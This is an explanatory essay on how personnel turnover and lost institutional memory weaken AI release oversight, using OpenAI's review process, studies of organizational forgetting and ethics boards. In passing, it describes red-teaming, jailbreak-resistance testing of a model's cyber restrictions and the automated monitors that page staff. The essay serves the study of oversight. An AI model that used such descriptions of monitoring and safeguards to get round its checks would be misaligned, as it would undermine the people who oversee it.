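# How personnel turnover weakens AI oversight over time

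## What AI oversight depends on its people for

Companies that build advanced AI systems check their own decisions before and after they release a model. They test the model for dangerous abilities, ask specialists to attack it, submit the results to a review group and give a board committee the right to review them again. An oversight arrangement is any standing group or procedure of this kind, inside or outside the company. It relies partly on written material and partly on what the people who run it know but haven't written down, such as why someone threw out a test, which earlier release was a close call, and whom to contact when a result looks wrong.

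Turnover means that the people in these roles leave and others take their place. They may resign, lose their jobs, rotate out at the end of a fixed term, or move to different work in the same company. A reorganization is a change in teams or reporting lines, which may shift work from one person to another without anyone leaving. Either can damage institutional memory, which is what an organization knows about its past decisions and their reasons, in records and in people's heads. The people who take over the work don't have their predecessors' memories, and a record is of little use to them if they don't know that it exists or why its author wrote it.

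### Who does the checking

Internal safety teams and review groups are closest to the work. The teams build and run the tests, and the review groups read the results and recommend what to do. Their members usually have other jobs in the company and answer to the executives whose plans they review.

Red teams are people assigned to find a system's failures by deliberately attacking or misusing it. Some work for the developer, and others work for outside evaluators, which test models with the developer's permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a September 2026 model, includes alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent testing group.

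External advisory bodies give a company expertise it lacks, but they generally have no power to approve or block its decisions. In December 2025 OpenAI announced one, the Frontier Risk Council, which would focus first on cybersecurity. Its members would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse, and the company planned to use their advice in its tests and safeguards.

Board committees have the most formal power but the least contact with the tests. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can demand reports from management and review management's decisions.

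### One release, step by step

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards in place during development.

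OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra against the thresholds in version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to "evolve" the framework and wrote that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current one.

A review at OpenAI first establishes whether the rules cover a deployment. They apply to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides doubtful cases. The criterion is written down, but the judgment of what counts as "plausible" comes from people who have made such decisions before. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts a related decision from April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1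 without a safety report on the ground that it was not a frontier model. A later reviewer with a similar model would want to know how close that decision was, but wouldn't be able to learn that from the written rule.

Staff then run automated evaluations, and for each one they decide in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

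The testing of Astra shows how much oversight depends on testers' judgment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set, and in the process it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it then built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The scores from such work go on record, but a tester's sense of which benchmarks are outdated, or of how hard the team tried before giving up on a line of attack, is recorded only if someone writes it down.

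Staff next compile a Capabilities Report for the SAG, with the results and any observations that should affect how the group interprets them. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI has no formula for turning the scores into a verdict and calls for holistic judgment of all the evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level. By 1 September, a little over three weeks later, it had concluded that Astra did.

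A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, matches each to a protection, gives evidence that the protection works and estimates the remaining risk. The written rules gave little guidance on protections for Astra. Version 2 of the framework has examples of suitable safeguards for the High level, but for the Critical level it has only an instruction to halt further development until the company has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, staff worked out the protections over the summer, and OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls and continued some of the rest. The reviewers of the next Critical model will need to know why the staff chose these protections over others.

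The SAG must decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this. A critique of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the safeguards sections generally don't specify the level of assurance required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can't tell from the framework whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI judged that it was, in combination with monitoring and other layers of protection, but only the people who took part in that judgment know how close it was.

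OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones and to need little new testing. This is sensible, but it makes each review depend on older reviews. A SAG member who joined last month is relying on tests that other people designed against the threats they had in mind at the time.

The SAG sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee), which makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, and it appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its rotating chair. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. It also commits to publishing its reasons for major deployments, but not to keeping internal records of leadership's reasoning. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI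 presented the conclusion on Astra as the company's, without separating the SAG's recommendation from leadership's decision. If an executive pushed back on a draft recommendation in conversation, or a reviewer softened one in advance, the main record would be the memories of the people involved.

The board's Safety and Security Committee comes last. It has "visibility into processes" and can require information, and the full board can reverse a decision where necessary. To use these powers well, committee members have to know what to ask for. They are unlikely to notice that a test has disappeared since the last release unless they remember it or someone tells them. The committee's membership has not been stable either. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, it included five of the company's technical and security leaders alongside board members. Obsolete found that by the following April, only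 two of the five still held the same or similar jobs.

Oversight continues after the decision. For its most capable models, OpenAI runs automated monitors during training and testing, and the most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Following this rule well takes people who have seen enough false alarms to recognize one. Some of what staff learn later is written down. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has a dated change log, in which OpenAI corrected health-test scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Newcomers can learn from the log what they would otherwise have to learn from a colleague who knew it.

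### Authority, influence and drift

Formal authority is power written into a rule, such as the right to review or block a release. Under the framework, the SAG can review and recommend, and the board can reverse decisions. Informal influence is the ability to change decisions through reputation, relationships and access. An advisory group that leadership may overrule depends heavily on informal influence, because the weight leadership gives its recommendations depends on how much it trusts the people making them.

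When someone leaves a post, their successor gets its authority but may not get their influence. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led OpenAI's Preparedness team until the company reassigned him in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role there "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion and may be unfair to Mądry's colleagues, but if it is even roughly right, his successor got the title and had to build the influence. Another former employee described safety procedures as so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. In a workplace like that, knowing whom to ask is a large part of institutional memory.

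Drift is a gradual, unintended change in the standards a body applies. It can happen in the release review because reviewers rely heavily on earlier cases to interpret "sufficiently". Suppose reviewers accept a slightly weaker safeguard as an exception because of a deadline. A year later, members who never heard about the deadline treat that case as normal and make their own small exception to it. Each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before, even though the standard has dropped. Drift can also make a body stricter, if newcomers copy a precaution long after the reason for it has gone.

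Deliberate changes to oversight, even unwelcome ones, are different from losses caused by turnover. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and gave less priority to safety drills, and it recorded both changes in a change log. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" in the same revision by dropping a promise to test models it had fine-tuned for risky subjects. If Adler is right, OpenAI gave that change little publicity but still made it deliberately.

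### Three readings of a departure

Suppose that the head of a safety team leaves, and a year later the company's reviews look weaker. The departure may have weakened oversight because the person took knowledge or influence along. It may instead have been a symptom, if management had already decided to give oversight less time, money or influence and the person left, or had to leave, because of that decision. In that case, oversight would have declined just as much under a more contented replacement. Or the departure may have been a transfer, in which other people took over the work without loss, and any apparent weakness has another cause or doesn't exist.

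One case from April 2025 fits all of these interpretations. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had succeeded Mądry as head of Preparedness at OpenAI, gave up the role to work on healthcare applications there. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated governance under the SAG and spread the remaining preparedness work over several teams, which is consistent with a transfer. A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, which would suggest a symptom, although the company disputed that picture of its testing. By the spokesperson's account, Candela had also been closely involved in preparing version 2 of the framework, so the people who still had to apply it were losing someone who knew the reasons behind it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in August 2026, when the Financial Times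 reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and OpenAI denied it. Neither disputed that senior staff in existing teams now held the work.

Better evidence on the order of events could help show whether a departure is a symptom of weakening oversight or a cause of it. If testing time, computing budgets or access to executives shrank before the person left, the departure looks more like a symptom. If they held steady and the quality of review fell only afterwards, the departure looks more like a cause.

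Where oversight gets worse also helps show the cause. When someone leaves and takes knowledge with them, the gaps appear in the work they did, such as a test that nobody can rerun, a known flaw that comes back, or a question about an old decision that no one can answer. Work that stayed in the same hands should be unaffected, and the gaps should narrow as a successor learns the job. A decision to weaken oversight would have wider effects, including in teams that lost nobody, and hiring an able successor would not repair them. If the work was transferred, each task should have a named new owner, tests should continue at the same depth, and reviewers should delay or change releases about as often as before when the risks are comparable.

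Some evidence that looks relevant is weak. A company can keep publishing safety reports of the usual length while the scrutiny behind them declines. A year without an accident may only mean that no model seriously tested the company's oversight. Statements from former employees and the company also need to be read with care. People who leave know things that outsiders do not, but they may have grievances, or agreements that limit what they can say. The company has an interest in describing every departure as a smooth handover.

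Staff departures can be both a cause and a symptom of weaker oversight. If management cuts back oversight, the staff who object most are likely to be among the first to leave, and their departure removes the people most likely to resist the next cut. To find out how far the departures weakened oversight and how far they resulted from its weakening, an investigator would need records of what reviewers recommended before and after the departures, and how often leadership followed those recommendations. OpenAI has committed to keeping a record of the recommendations, in its Safety Advisory Group's documented decisions and reasoning. Outsiders mostly have to rely on system cards, press reports and accounts from former staff.

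## How much knowledge an organization loses when people leave

Outsiders can't measure how much an AI company's reviewers forget, because they don't have the records. But economists and management researchers have measured forgetting in workplaces where performance is easier to count or time, such as shipyards, aircraft plants, pizza stores and ambulance services. They define organizational forgetting as the loss over time of an organization's stock of experience. It happens partly because people who stay get out of practice and partly because people who leave take knowledge with them. Refresher training can slow the loss of skill among those who stay, but it doesn't bring back what former employees knew.

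### A model of forgetting

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, built a model that separates these two losses. It starts with a single worker, whose experience at the end of a period is what remains of the old experience plus whatever the worker has gained since:

e(t) = λ × e(t−1) + φ(t)

Here e is the worker's stock of experience, φ is new experience from the latest period, and λ (lambda) is the retention rate, the share of old experience that still helps with the work. If λ is 1, a job from ten years ago is worth as much as one from yesterday, while if λ is 0.8, old experience loses a fifth of its value every period. Experience can lose value because the worker forgets or because the work changes, and λ covers both.

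The firm's experience is the sum for three groups of people:

- Staff who stay keep the share λ of their past experience and add new experience to it.
- Staff who leave add nothing new. Of what they knew, the firm keeps a share γ (gamma) each period, presumably through records and through colleagues who learned from them.
- New staff start with no past experience at the firm. Their early work adds to the firm's stock at a rate μ (mu), where 1 means that a newcomer's practice is worth as much as a veteran's.

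How much knowledge a firm loses when someone leaves depends mainly on the difference between how much it keeps of a current employee's past experience and how much it keeps of a former employee's. Earlier researchers had to assume that the two amounts were equal, because they had only totals for whole firms and couldn't separate the experience of people who had left from that of people who had stayed.

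When an average worker with past experience e leaves, the loss in that period has up to three parts. The worker would have lost e × (1−λ) even if they had stayed. The firm loses a further e × (λ−γ) because they left. If newcomers' practice is worth less than a veteran's, the firm also loses φ × (1−μ) while the replacement learns the job.

### Ambulance crews in Mississippi

David and Brachet applied the model to ambulance crews in Mississippi. They reconstructed each paramedic's history from about 613,000 trauma runs (car crashes, falls, shootings and the like) from 1991 to 2005. For the runs from 2001 onward, they measured performance as the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at a hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Crews stabilize patients but can't give them definitive care, so a shorter time is better, other things being equal.

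Ambulance work suits this kind of study because dispatchers send whichever unit is near and free, so experienced paramedics don't get systematically easier patients. The researchers found almost no link between a paramedic's experience and the type of patient or scene, and they also controlled for the injury, the procedures, the hour and many other factors. As a check, they ran their paramedic-level analysis on the delay between the emergency call and the alert, which paramedics can't influence. They found no learning or forgetting in that delay, as expected if the main results reflect what paramedics know.

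In the model that treats each firm as a single pool of experience, about 70% of that experience lasted from one quarter to the next, so about 24% was left after a year. In the model that separates current from former employees, a firm kept an estimated 77% of a current employee's past experience each quarter (λ = 0.771) and 37% of a former employee's (γ = 0.369).

Suppose that a paramedic has 100 units of experience today. Leaving aside anything the paramedic learns from now on, the estimates imply the following:

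| Quarters from now | Units left if the person stays | Units left if the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 77 | 37 |
| 2 | 59 | 14 |
| 3 | 46 | 5 |
| 4 | 35 | 2 |

In practice, someone else takes over and starts learning. Suppose the paramedic who left was gaining 23 units a quarter, just enough to keep the stock at 100, and a complete novice gains experience at the same rate. After a year the firm has about 67 units where it would have had 100, and after two years it has about 88. The gap closes quickly because the first paramedic's old experience would have lost most of its value by then.

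David and Brachet attribute about 62% of forgetting to turnover and 38% to rust. These shares apply when a novice replaces an average paramedic. They rest on a very imprecise estimate of μ, so the study can't establish whether a newcomer's practice is worth less than a veteran's. But this uncertainty has little effect on the split, since turnover's share would be 64% if newcomers' practice counted in full and 68% if it counted for nothing.

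An organization can lose a lot of experience and perform only slightly worse. By one estimate, a paramedic with 50% more experience delivers patients about 40 seconds sooner on a trip that averages 36 minutes, and each extra day since a paramedic's last trauma run adds about one second to the trip.

### Who leaves and how many

Many studies of turnover use hiring and separation rates, the shares of staff who join and leave in a given period. David and Brachet tried these too. Across the state, firms with higher rates had much longer ambulance times, but this pattern disappeared when they compared each contract area only with itself at other times. They suggest that the original pattern came from geography, because small firms have higher turnover rates and are common in rural areas, where ambulances have farther to drive.

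The rates also added nothing to the full model. This makes sense because the amount of knowledge an organization loses depends more on who leaves than on how many leave. If two identical firms each replace one paramedic, but one loses a veteran and the other loses someone who arrived last month, they report the same turnover but lose very different amounts of experience. For the same reason, an AI company's attrition figure is a poor guide to what its oversight has lost. A safety team of ten that loses two people may have lost the two who designed its tests or the two who joined most recently.

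The number of departures can still matter for performance in general. In a 2013 meta-analysis, summarized in a British Psychological Society digest, Park and Shaw concluded that rising turnover puts organizational performance at risk. For dismissals alone, they found no relationship distinguishable from zero, possibly because the gain from losing poor performers cancels the cost of replacing them. That explanation wouldn't apply to a company that dismissed a capable critic.

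Evidence from the COVID vaccination campaign of 2021 is harder to reconcile with the ambulance study. *Organizational Memory and Snap Back Performance in Public Agencies* (2025) used payroll data from 45 US states to study how health departments handled the campaign and to test whether memory matters more for rare tasks than for routine ones. Recent turnover rates predicted performance better than the retention of long-serving employees did. One possible reason is that high turnover leaves vacancies and half-trained staff when an emergency arrives, however much the veterans remember. Another is that the veterans' experience had little to do with a vaccination campaign of that size. In either case, keeping a few long-serving employees may not make up for heavy losses among the rest of the staff.

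### Why some studies found little forgetting

The ambulance results are at the stronger end of the evidence. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, describe several earlier attempts that failed to link turnover to productivity. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that hiring and firing made no significant difference to productivity in US shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) suspected that turnover explained why knowledge faded so fast in 36 pizza stores, but their data didn't confirm it.

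Other researchers doubt that the organizations forgot much. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using data from the US National Archives that accounted for changes in the mix of ships. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

Economists have similarly reassessed organizational forgetting in aircraft production. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes how Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski studied costs around strikes at two aircraft makers. During the strikes, managers and supervisors took the assembly workers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal, which the economists attributed to individual workers getting rusty while the organization retained its knowledge. They then showed that parts shortages and strikes could explain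 most of the cost increases that others had attributed to organizational forgetting.

The older studies might have missed an effect of turnover because of how they measured turnover and experience. David and Brachet point out that these studies could measure turnover only through hiring and separation rates, which don't show who left. López and Suñé add that researchers often measure a firm's experience by its total output to date, which can never fall and so can't show a loss. These points explain the null results on turnover, but they don't resolve the objection that researchers have mistaken other disruptions for forgetting. The ambulance study is less open to that objection because it follows individuals and includes the check on dispatch delays.

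López and Suñé studied 225 shifts between April 2005 and May 2006 at a plant where workers cut salted cod by hand with mechanical saws. They chose the plant because its staff changed abruptly while the equipment, layout, supervisors and products stayed essentially the same. At first about three permanent workers ran the line. When demand peaked, the company brought in temporary workers with no experience, and the crew grew to between six and ten. Later it shrank to five or six, nearly all of them permanent.

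Efficiency here is the ratio of the crew's output to what the company's standard times predicted for the hours worked. The original crew scored above 1.2, beating the standard by more than 20%. After the temporary workers arrived, the score fell to about 0.8, and it dipped again with each further newcomer. It rose above 1 again once the line went back to permanent staff. In the model fitted to these data, doubling the crew's average experience raises efficiency by about 32%.

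The experienced cutters had stayed through the slump, but the newcomers lowered the group's average experience. Part of the drop came from newcomers working slowly, which is sensible beside a fast blade. This was a single production line with no comparison group, and the novices always arrived when demand was high, so the exact size of the drop may not carry over elsewhere. But the case shows how a group can get worse without losing any veterans. A review group that doubles in size for a busy year of releases could have the same trouble, although newcomers may also bring knowledge the veterans lack, as in James March's model of organizational learning.

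### Where the knowledge sits

The effect of a departure also depends on how people divide the work. Carley (1992), in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, simulated teams and hierarchies with different rates of turnover as they faced a stream of similar but not identical problems. No one person had all the information or skill needed to solve a problem, and people based their decisions on their own past experience. Teams generally learned faster and better, but high turnover did less damage to hierarchies, particularly on tasks that people couldn't split into separate parts.

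Decisions about releasing an AI model look like tasks of that kind. Whether a model's hacking ability is acceptable depends on how well the safeguards work, and whether the safeguards are good enough depends on what attackers could do with the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team that reports to the company's leadership, has features of both structures. Carley's results suggest that such a group gains a lot from pooling its members' experience but is vulnerable when many of them leave. In the simulation, memory lies partly in individuals and partly in the advisory relationships between them, so a departure can also weaken the remaining group. These results come only from a simulation, though, and the hierarchies that withstood turnover better did not necessarily make better decisions.

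*When does employee turnover matter?* (Hong, 2025) analyzed information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies from fiscal years 2015 to 2021. Turnover among technology staff was associated with project delays, but the delays were smaller where a chief information officer had central authority and where agencies had standardized their tasks. These conditions helped especially when people left voluntarily and when managers left.

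Organizations can also build knowledge into their tools. Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, studied 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from everyday practice and 13% of the gains from deliberate improvement projects. They lost less when the knowledge was in technology than when it was in routines or in people. An automated safety test should likewise outlast a habit of checking by hand, but someone still has to notice when the test is out of date, as OpenAI's testers did with ExploitBench.

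### Ambulance runs and rare risks

The figures of 35 units for a person who stays and 2 for one who leaves do not apply to a safety team. The ambulance study measures speed on a task that people repeat often. David and Brachet cite research in which speed declined more readily than accuracy, and in which skills faded fastest on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. They also caution against generalizing to joint work, where it is hard to trace the result to any one person. A release review is joint work with few fixed steps, and its quality has little to do with speed.

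This suggests that reviewers may forget less than paramedics do. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* supports that view. It analyzed seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge over time. However, a reviewer may leave behind only a verdict, whereas architects and engineers normally leave drawings and calculations.

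Other differences make turnover seem more dangerous for oversight. The average paramedic in Mississippi handled 18 trauma runs every three months, each ending with a patient at a hospital and a recorded time. A novice in that job gets practice and feedback within days. A safety reviewer may review many releases without seeing a model that could cause a disaster, and a wrong approval can go unnoticed for months.

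Even in manufacturing, mistakes that surface late are hard to connect with staff changes. To make that connection, *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* had to trace nearly 50 million mobile devices back to the assembly line and week that produced them, and match those records with four years of repairs and replacements. The paper identifies worker turnover as a significant and underrecognized influence on reliability. An AI company with a few major releases a year couldn't run a comparable analysis on its reviewers.

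The loss also depends on the kind of knowledge. A new paramedic can rebuild a lost skill by practicing, but a new reviewer can't learn through practice why a predecessor rejected a test. If knowledge of past decisions keeps 98% of its value each quarter (an invented figure), a veteran needs to gain only 2 units a quarter to maintain a stock of 100. A replacement who starts from nothing and learns at the same rate has about 15 units after two years, compared with 88 for the firm in the ambulance example. Knowledge that lasts therefore takes the longest to rebuild after a departure, unless somebody has written it down.

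Turnover does less harm to a firm when new technology has made the departing employees' skills obsolete. Much of what a red team knows about breaking last year's model may be useless on this year's, so losing that knowledge when the team leaves may do little harm. Knowing why a safety limit was set, or how a near miss happened, should stay useful for longer.

### The chance that someone still remembers

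For the reasons behind a decision, a simple question may be more useful than a retention rate: how likely is it that anyone who took part is still there to ask? Suppose that n people took part and that each has the same chance q of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that a given person is still there after t years is (1−q)^t. The chance that this person has gone is 1−(1−q)^t, and the chance that all n have gone is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one remains is therefore:

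1 − (1 − (1−q)^t)^n

In a hypothetical group of five participants where 30% of people leave each year, each participant has a 34% chance of still being there after three years. The chance that at least one of the five remains is about 88%, which explains why a group with fairly heavy turnover can seem to retain its knowledge.

The calculation assumes that people leave one at a time for unrelated reasons. A reorganization or mass departure could also disperse the whole team at once, leaving nobody who took part available. If the chance of this is 25% each year, the chance that the team avoids it for three years is 0.75³, or about 42%. Multiplying the earlier figure by this probability reduces it by more than half, to about 37%.

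| People who took part | Chance that at least one remains after three years | The same, with a 25% yearly risk of dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 14% |
| 3 | 72% | 30% |
| 5 | 88% | 37% |
| 10 | 99% | 42% |

Involving more people in a decision protects well against individual departures but not against dispersal. The chance in the last column can't go above 42%, however many people take part. Staggered terms spread out planned departures, but they can't stop a company from breaking up the team either.

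The chances in the rows for larger groups are also too high, because they assume that every participant knows the reasons. If only one of the five understood why the group had rejected a safeguard, the top row applies, and the chance that the explanation is still available is 34%, or 14% with the risk of dispersal included. Even if all five understood, one remaining person may misremember, and the chance that fewer than two will be left to compare recollections is 44% before counting any dispersal.

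An exit rate of 30% isn't extreme for people in such roles. The company leaders on OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee changed jobs at about twice that rate. But some people who change jobs can still be reached. A former reviewer who now works on another product could answer a question about an old decision if a successor knew to ask.

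## How research ethics boards remember and forget past decisions

An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Its members read a study's protocol, the written plan of what the researchers will do and to whom, and judge whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. They can approve the study, demand changes or reject it. *Regulating Human Research* explains that this duty comes from federal regulations, whose main requirement is that IRBs review federally funded research on people. Most members are professors, doctors or laypeople who do this work alongside another job.

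A research ethics board resembles a release review at an AI company more closely than an ambulance crew does. A board's membership changes, every case is a little different, and the standard is a phrase that members have to interpret. Boards also get poor feedback. Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Managing What You Can't Measure* that nobody has a system for counting the harms that research does to participants, and that it would be hard to trace those harms to a board's decision anyway. Since members can't learn much from results, they have to rely on what they know of earlier decisions.

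### Judging by earlier cases

The best evidence on how members reason comes from the sociologist Laura Stark, who recorded the meetings of three boards for a year and interviewed the chairs of many others. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), Stark writes that board members reason by analogy. They ask what the protocol in front of them resembles and what they did last time, and seldom start from the general rules. Stark calls these earlier decisions local precedents, which she defined in an earlier article as shorthand rules, drawn from previous cases, that help a board stay consistent with itself even if its decisions don't match those of other boards.

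Stark gave 18 boards a proposal for a hypothetical study to test whether companies screen out former convicts according to race. Inside Higher Ed, which interviewed her in 2012, reported that all 18 gave "very different" responses. Stark attributes this to members seeing the proposal through the cases they already knew. Suppose one board had once dealt with an angry employer who had taken part in a study without knowing it. Its members would start from that episode, while a board that had approved several such studies without trouble would start from those.

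Other researchers, drawing on surveys, attribute such disagreements to resources. They think boards with more staff, time and training would decide more alike. The 18 responses fit either explanation. The year of meetings favors Stark's, because she heard members compare new protocols with old ones. But she heard this at only three boards, after six others had turned her down, and the chairs of those three were unusually keen to help.

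If Stark is right, a board's standards depend on which members are present. The regulations don't settle what counts as a "risk" or a "benefit" in a given study, so the board has to rely on an earlier case, which a member has to bring up. Stark found that decisions depended partly on which member made the most persuasive claim to know about the matter, so a precedent that only a quiet newcomer remembers may have little influence.

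Some of what board members remember is about people. At one meeting Stark observed, a researcher needed to bend the letter of the rules to recruit suitable subjects. A psychologist on the board urged his colleagues to let her, partly because he knew her to be "very conscientious". They agreed, and the chair accepted that the government might reprimand them. A later member could find this approval in the files but wouldn't know how much it depended on the psychologist's trust in her, and might take it as permission for anyone to do the same, or as a mistake.

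In a talk summarized in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Stark argued that a board with high turnover is likely to decide similar cases differently over time, because members have to rely on individual memory. She also argued that low turnover is likely to make a board develop inertia and look for a narrower set of problems. Both claims are reasonable inferences from how she saw members reason, but they remain predictions because she had not compared boards with high and low turnover.

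As the second prediction suggests, remembering past decisions can mislead a board. Stark warned that boards sometimes apply an old precedent to a new method that it doesn't fit. Some boards have adopted term limits to bring in people who know newer kinds of research and to address the worry, which Stark called "real or imagined", that long-serving members make a board conservative.

### A decade of approvals

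The clearest report of a board forgetting something comes from people who deal with boards from the outside. For *Institutional community engagement leader perspectives on supporting ethical community-engaged research* (2025), Cargill, Shore and colleagues wrote to the heads of community engagement programs at all 62 lead institutions in a federal network of medical research centers. These programs help researchers work with local residents as partners, and sometimes as members of the research team. The study included 17 interviews, averaging 46 minutes, and grouped the responses into barriers and ways around them.

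One interviewee thought that "so much turnover" at the local institutional review board (IRB), and the resulting loss of institutional memory, had made it harder to add community members as investigators. During the pandemic, reviewers there objected that a study team couldn't include anyone from outside the university, and the interviewee pointed to "this decade of history" to show that it could. Another interviewee said that a change of IRB leadership meant starting over, because the board's support for such work was not yet part of its normal procedures.

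One resignation is not enough for a board to lose a practice like this. If the board had approved outside investigators repeatedly for ten years, each new group of reviewers should have encountered the practice while older colleagues could still explain it. For the knowledge to disappear, several of the people who had handled recent cases probably left at around the same time, or the reviewers had never discussed those cases with one another. The second explanation is plausible because interviewees often complained of having to "reinvent the wheel" when reviewers treated each community project as a new problem. A board that works this way can forget its past decisions even if no members leave.

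The evidence is limited because all the interviewees were advocates of community research, and the account of the forgotten practice comes from only one of them. Nobody asked the reviewers, who may have had a reason for their objection, such as a change in university policy. Even so, the episode is what one would expect if people took knowledge with them when they left, because the missing knowledge was about a specific past practice and the board needed someone else to supply it.

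In this case, the person who remembered was an applicant with an interest in the answer. Applicants have much more reason to tell new reviewers what earlier reviewers allowed than what they turned down. The same could happen at an AI company if new safety reviewers had to ask a product team how earlier reviewers had treated a similar model.

Turnover can also break the personal contacts that make review go smoothly. One interviewee described going to a trusted acquaintance at the IRB for help with an application instead of calling the assigned reviewer. Several others mentioned the value of a "champion" inside the IRB who already understood community research and could explain it to colleagues. When such a person leaves, an applicant can have a much harder time with the same form.

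### What the minutes leave out

Boards keep records, and a federal rule specifies what their minutes must include (Rosenfeld, *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, 2020). Minutes must show who attended, what the board did and how the vote divided. They must also give the basis for requiring changes to a study or disapproving it, and summarize the discussion of disputed ("controverted") issues and how the board resolved them.

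The rule does not require boards to record their reasons for an undisputed approval. A board might consider whether a local resident could serve as an investigator, find no problem and approve the study without changes. The minutes need only record the approval and the vote. A reviewer who reads them ten years later can tell that the board allowed the arrangement, but not whether the members thought it through or failed to notice it. Under this rule, the reasons for a refusal are more likely to survive than the reasons for an approval. That would help explain how a board could forget a decade of approvals, although Cargill and colleagues do not describe how that board kept its minutes.

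In practice the minutes may hold even less than this. Rosenfeld calls them "typically uninformative" and suspects that boards write down the minimum because of concerns about liability and privacy. He designs review software, so he has some interest in finding the existing records poor, but the wording of the rule supports his claim for undisputed approvals.

The way boards reach agreement makes their records even less informative. Votes are nearly always unanimous. Stark told Inside Higher Ed that members tend to arrive with disagreements and leave with genuine consensus. She also found that the official documents describe the board as a single actor evaluating the study. A later reader would struggle to learn which member had doubts or what argument resolved them, which are the most useful details when a similar case comes up.

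This matters within a single study because a board reviews the same project many times. It considers amendments, safety findings and changes to the consent form, and carries out continuing reviews while the research runs. The members at a later meeting may not be the ones who approved the study. They can read the original submission, but as Rosenfeld notes, starting from scratch takes a lot of work, and many boards are already busy.

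The searchable archives of past decisions that Stark and others propose would make precedents easier to find, but board members might not be willing to use them. An interviewee in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* says that each board has "its own learning curve" and that, if told how another board had resolved an issue, its staff would thank the caller and work it out for themselves. New members may feel the same way about their predecessors' conclusions.

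### Stricter, laxer or wider

People who complain that ethics boards have drifted may mean that the boards have become stricter, become laxer, or taken on matters outside their job. The evidence differs for each complaint, and very little of it concerns turnover.

Complaints of growing strictness come mostly from applicants. *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* (2013) examines trials that assign whole groups, such as hospitals, to different treatments. One primary care researcher in the study recalled getting approval quite comfortably until about five years earlier, while another said that committees had become comfortable with these trials as they got used to them. Both may be right about their own committees. As reported, neither researcher attributed the change to a change of members.

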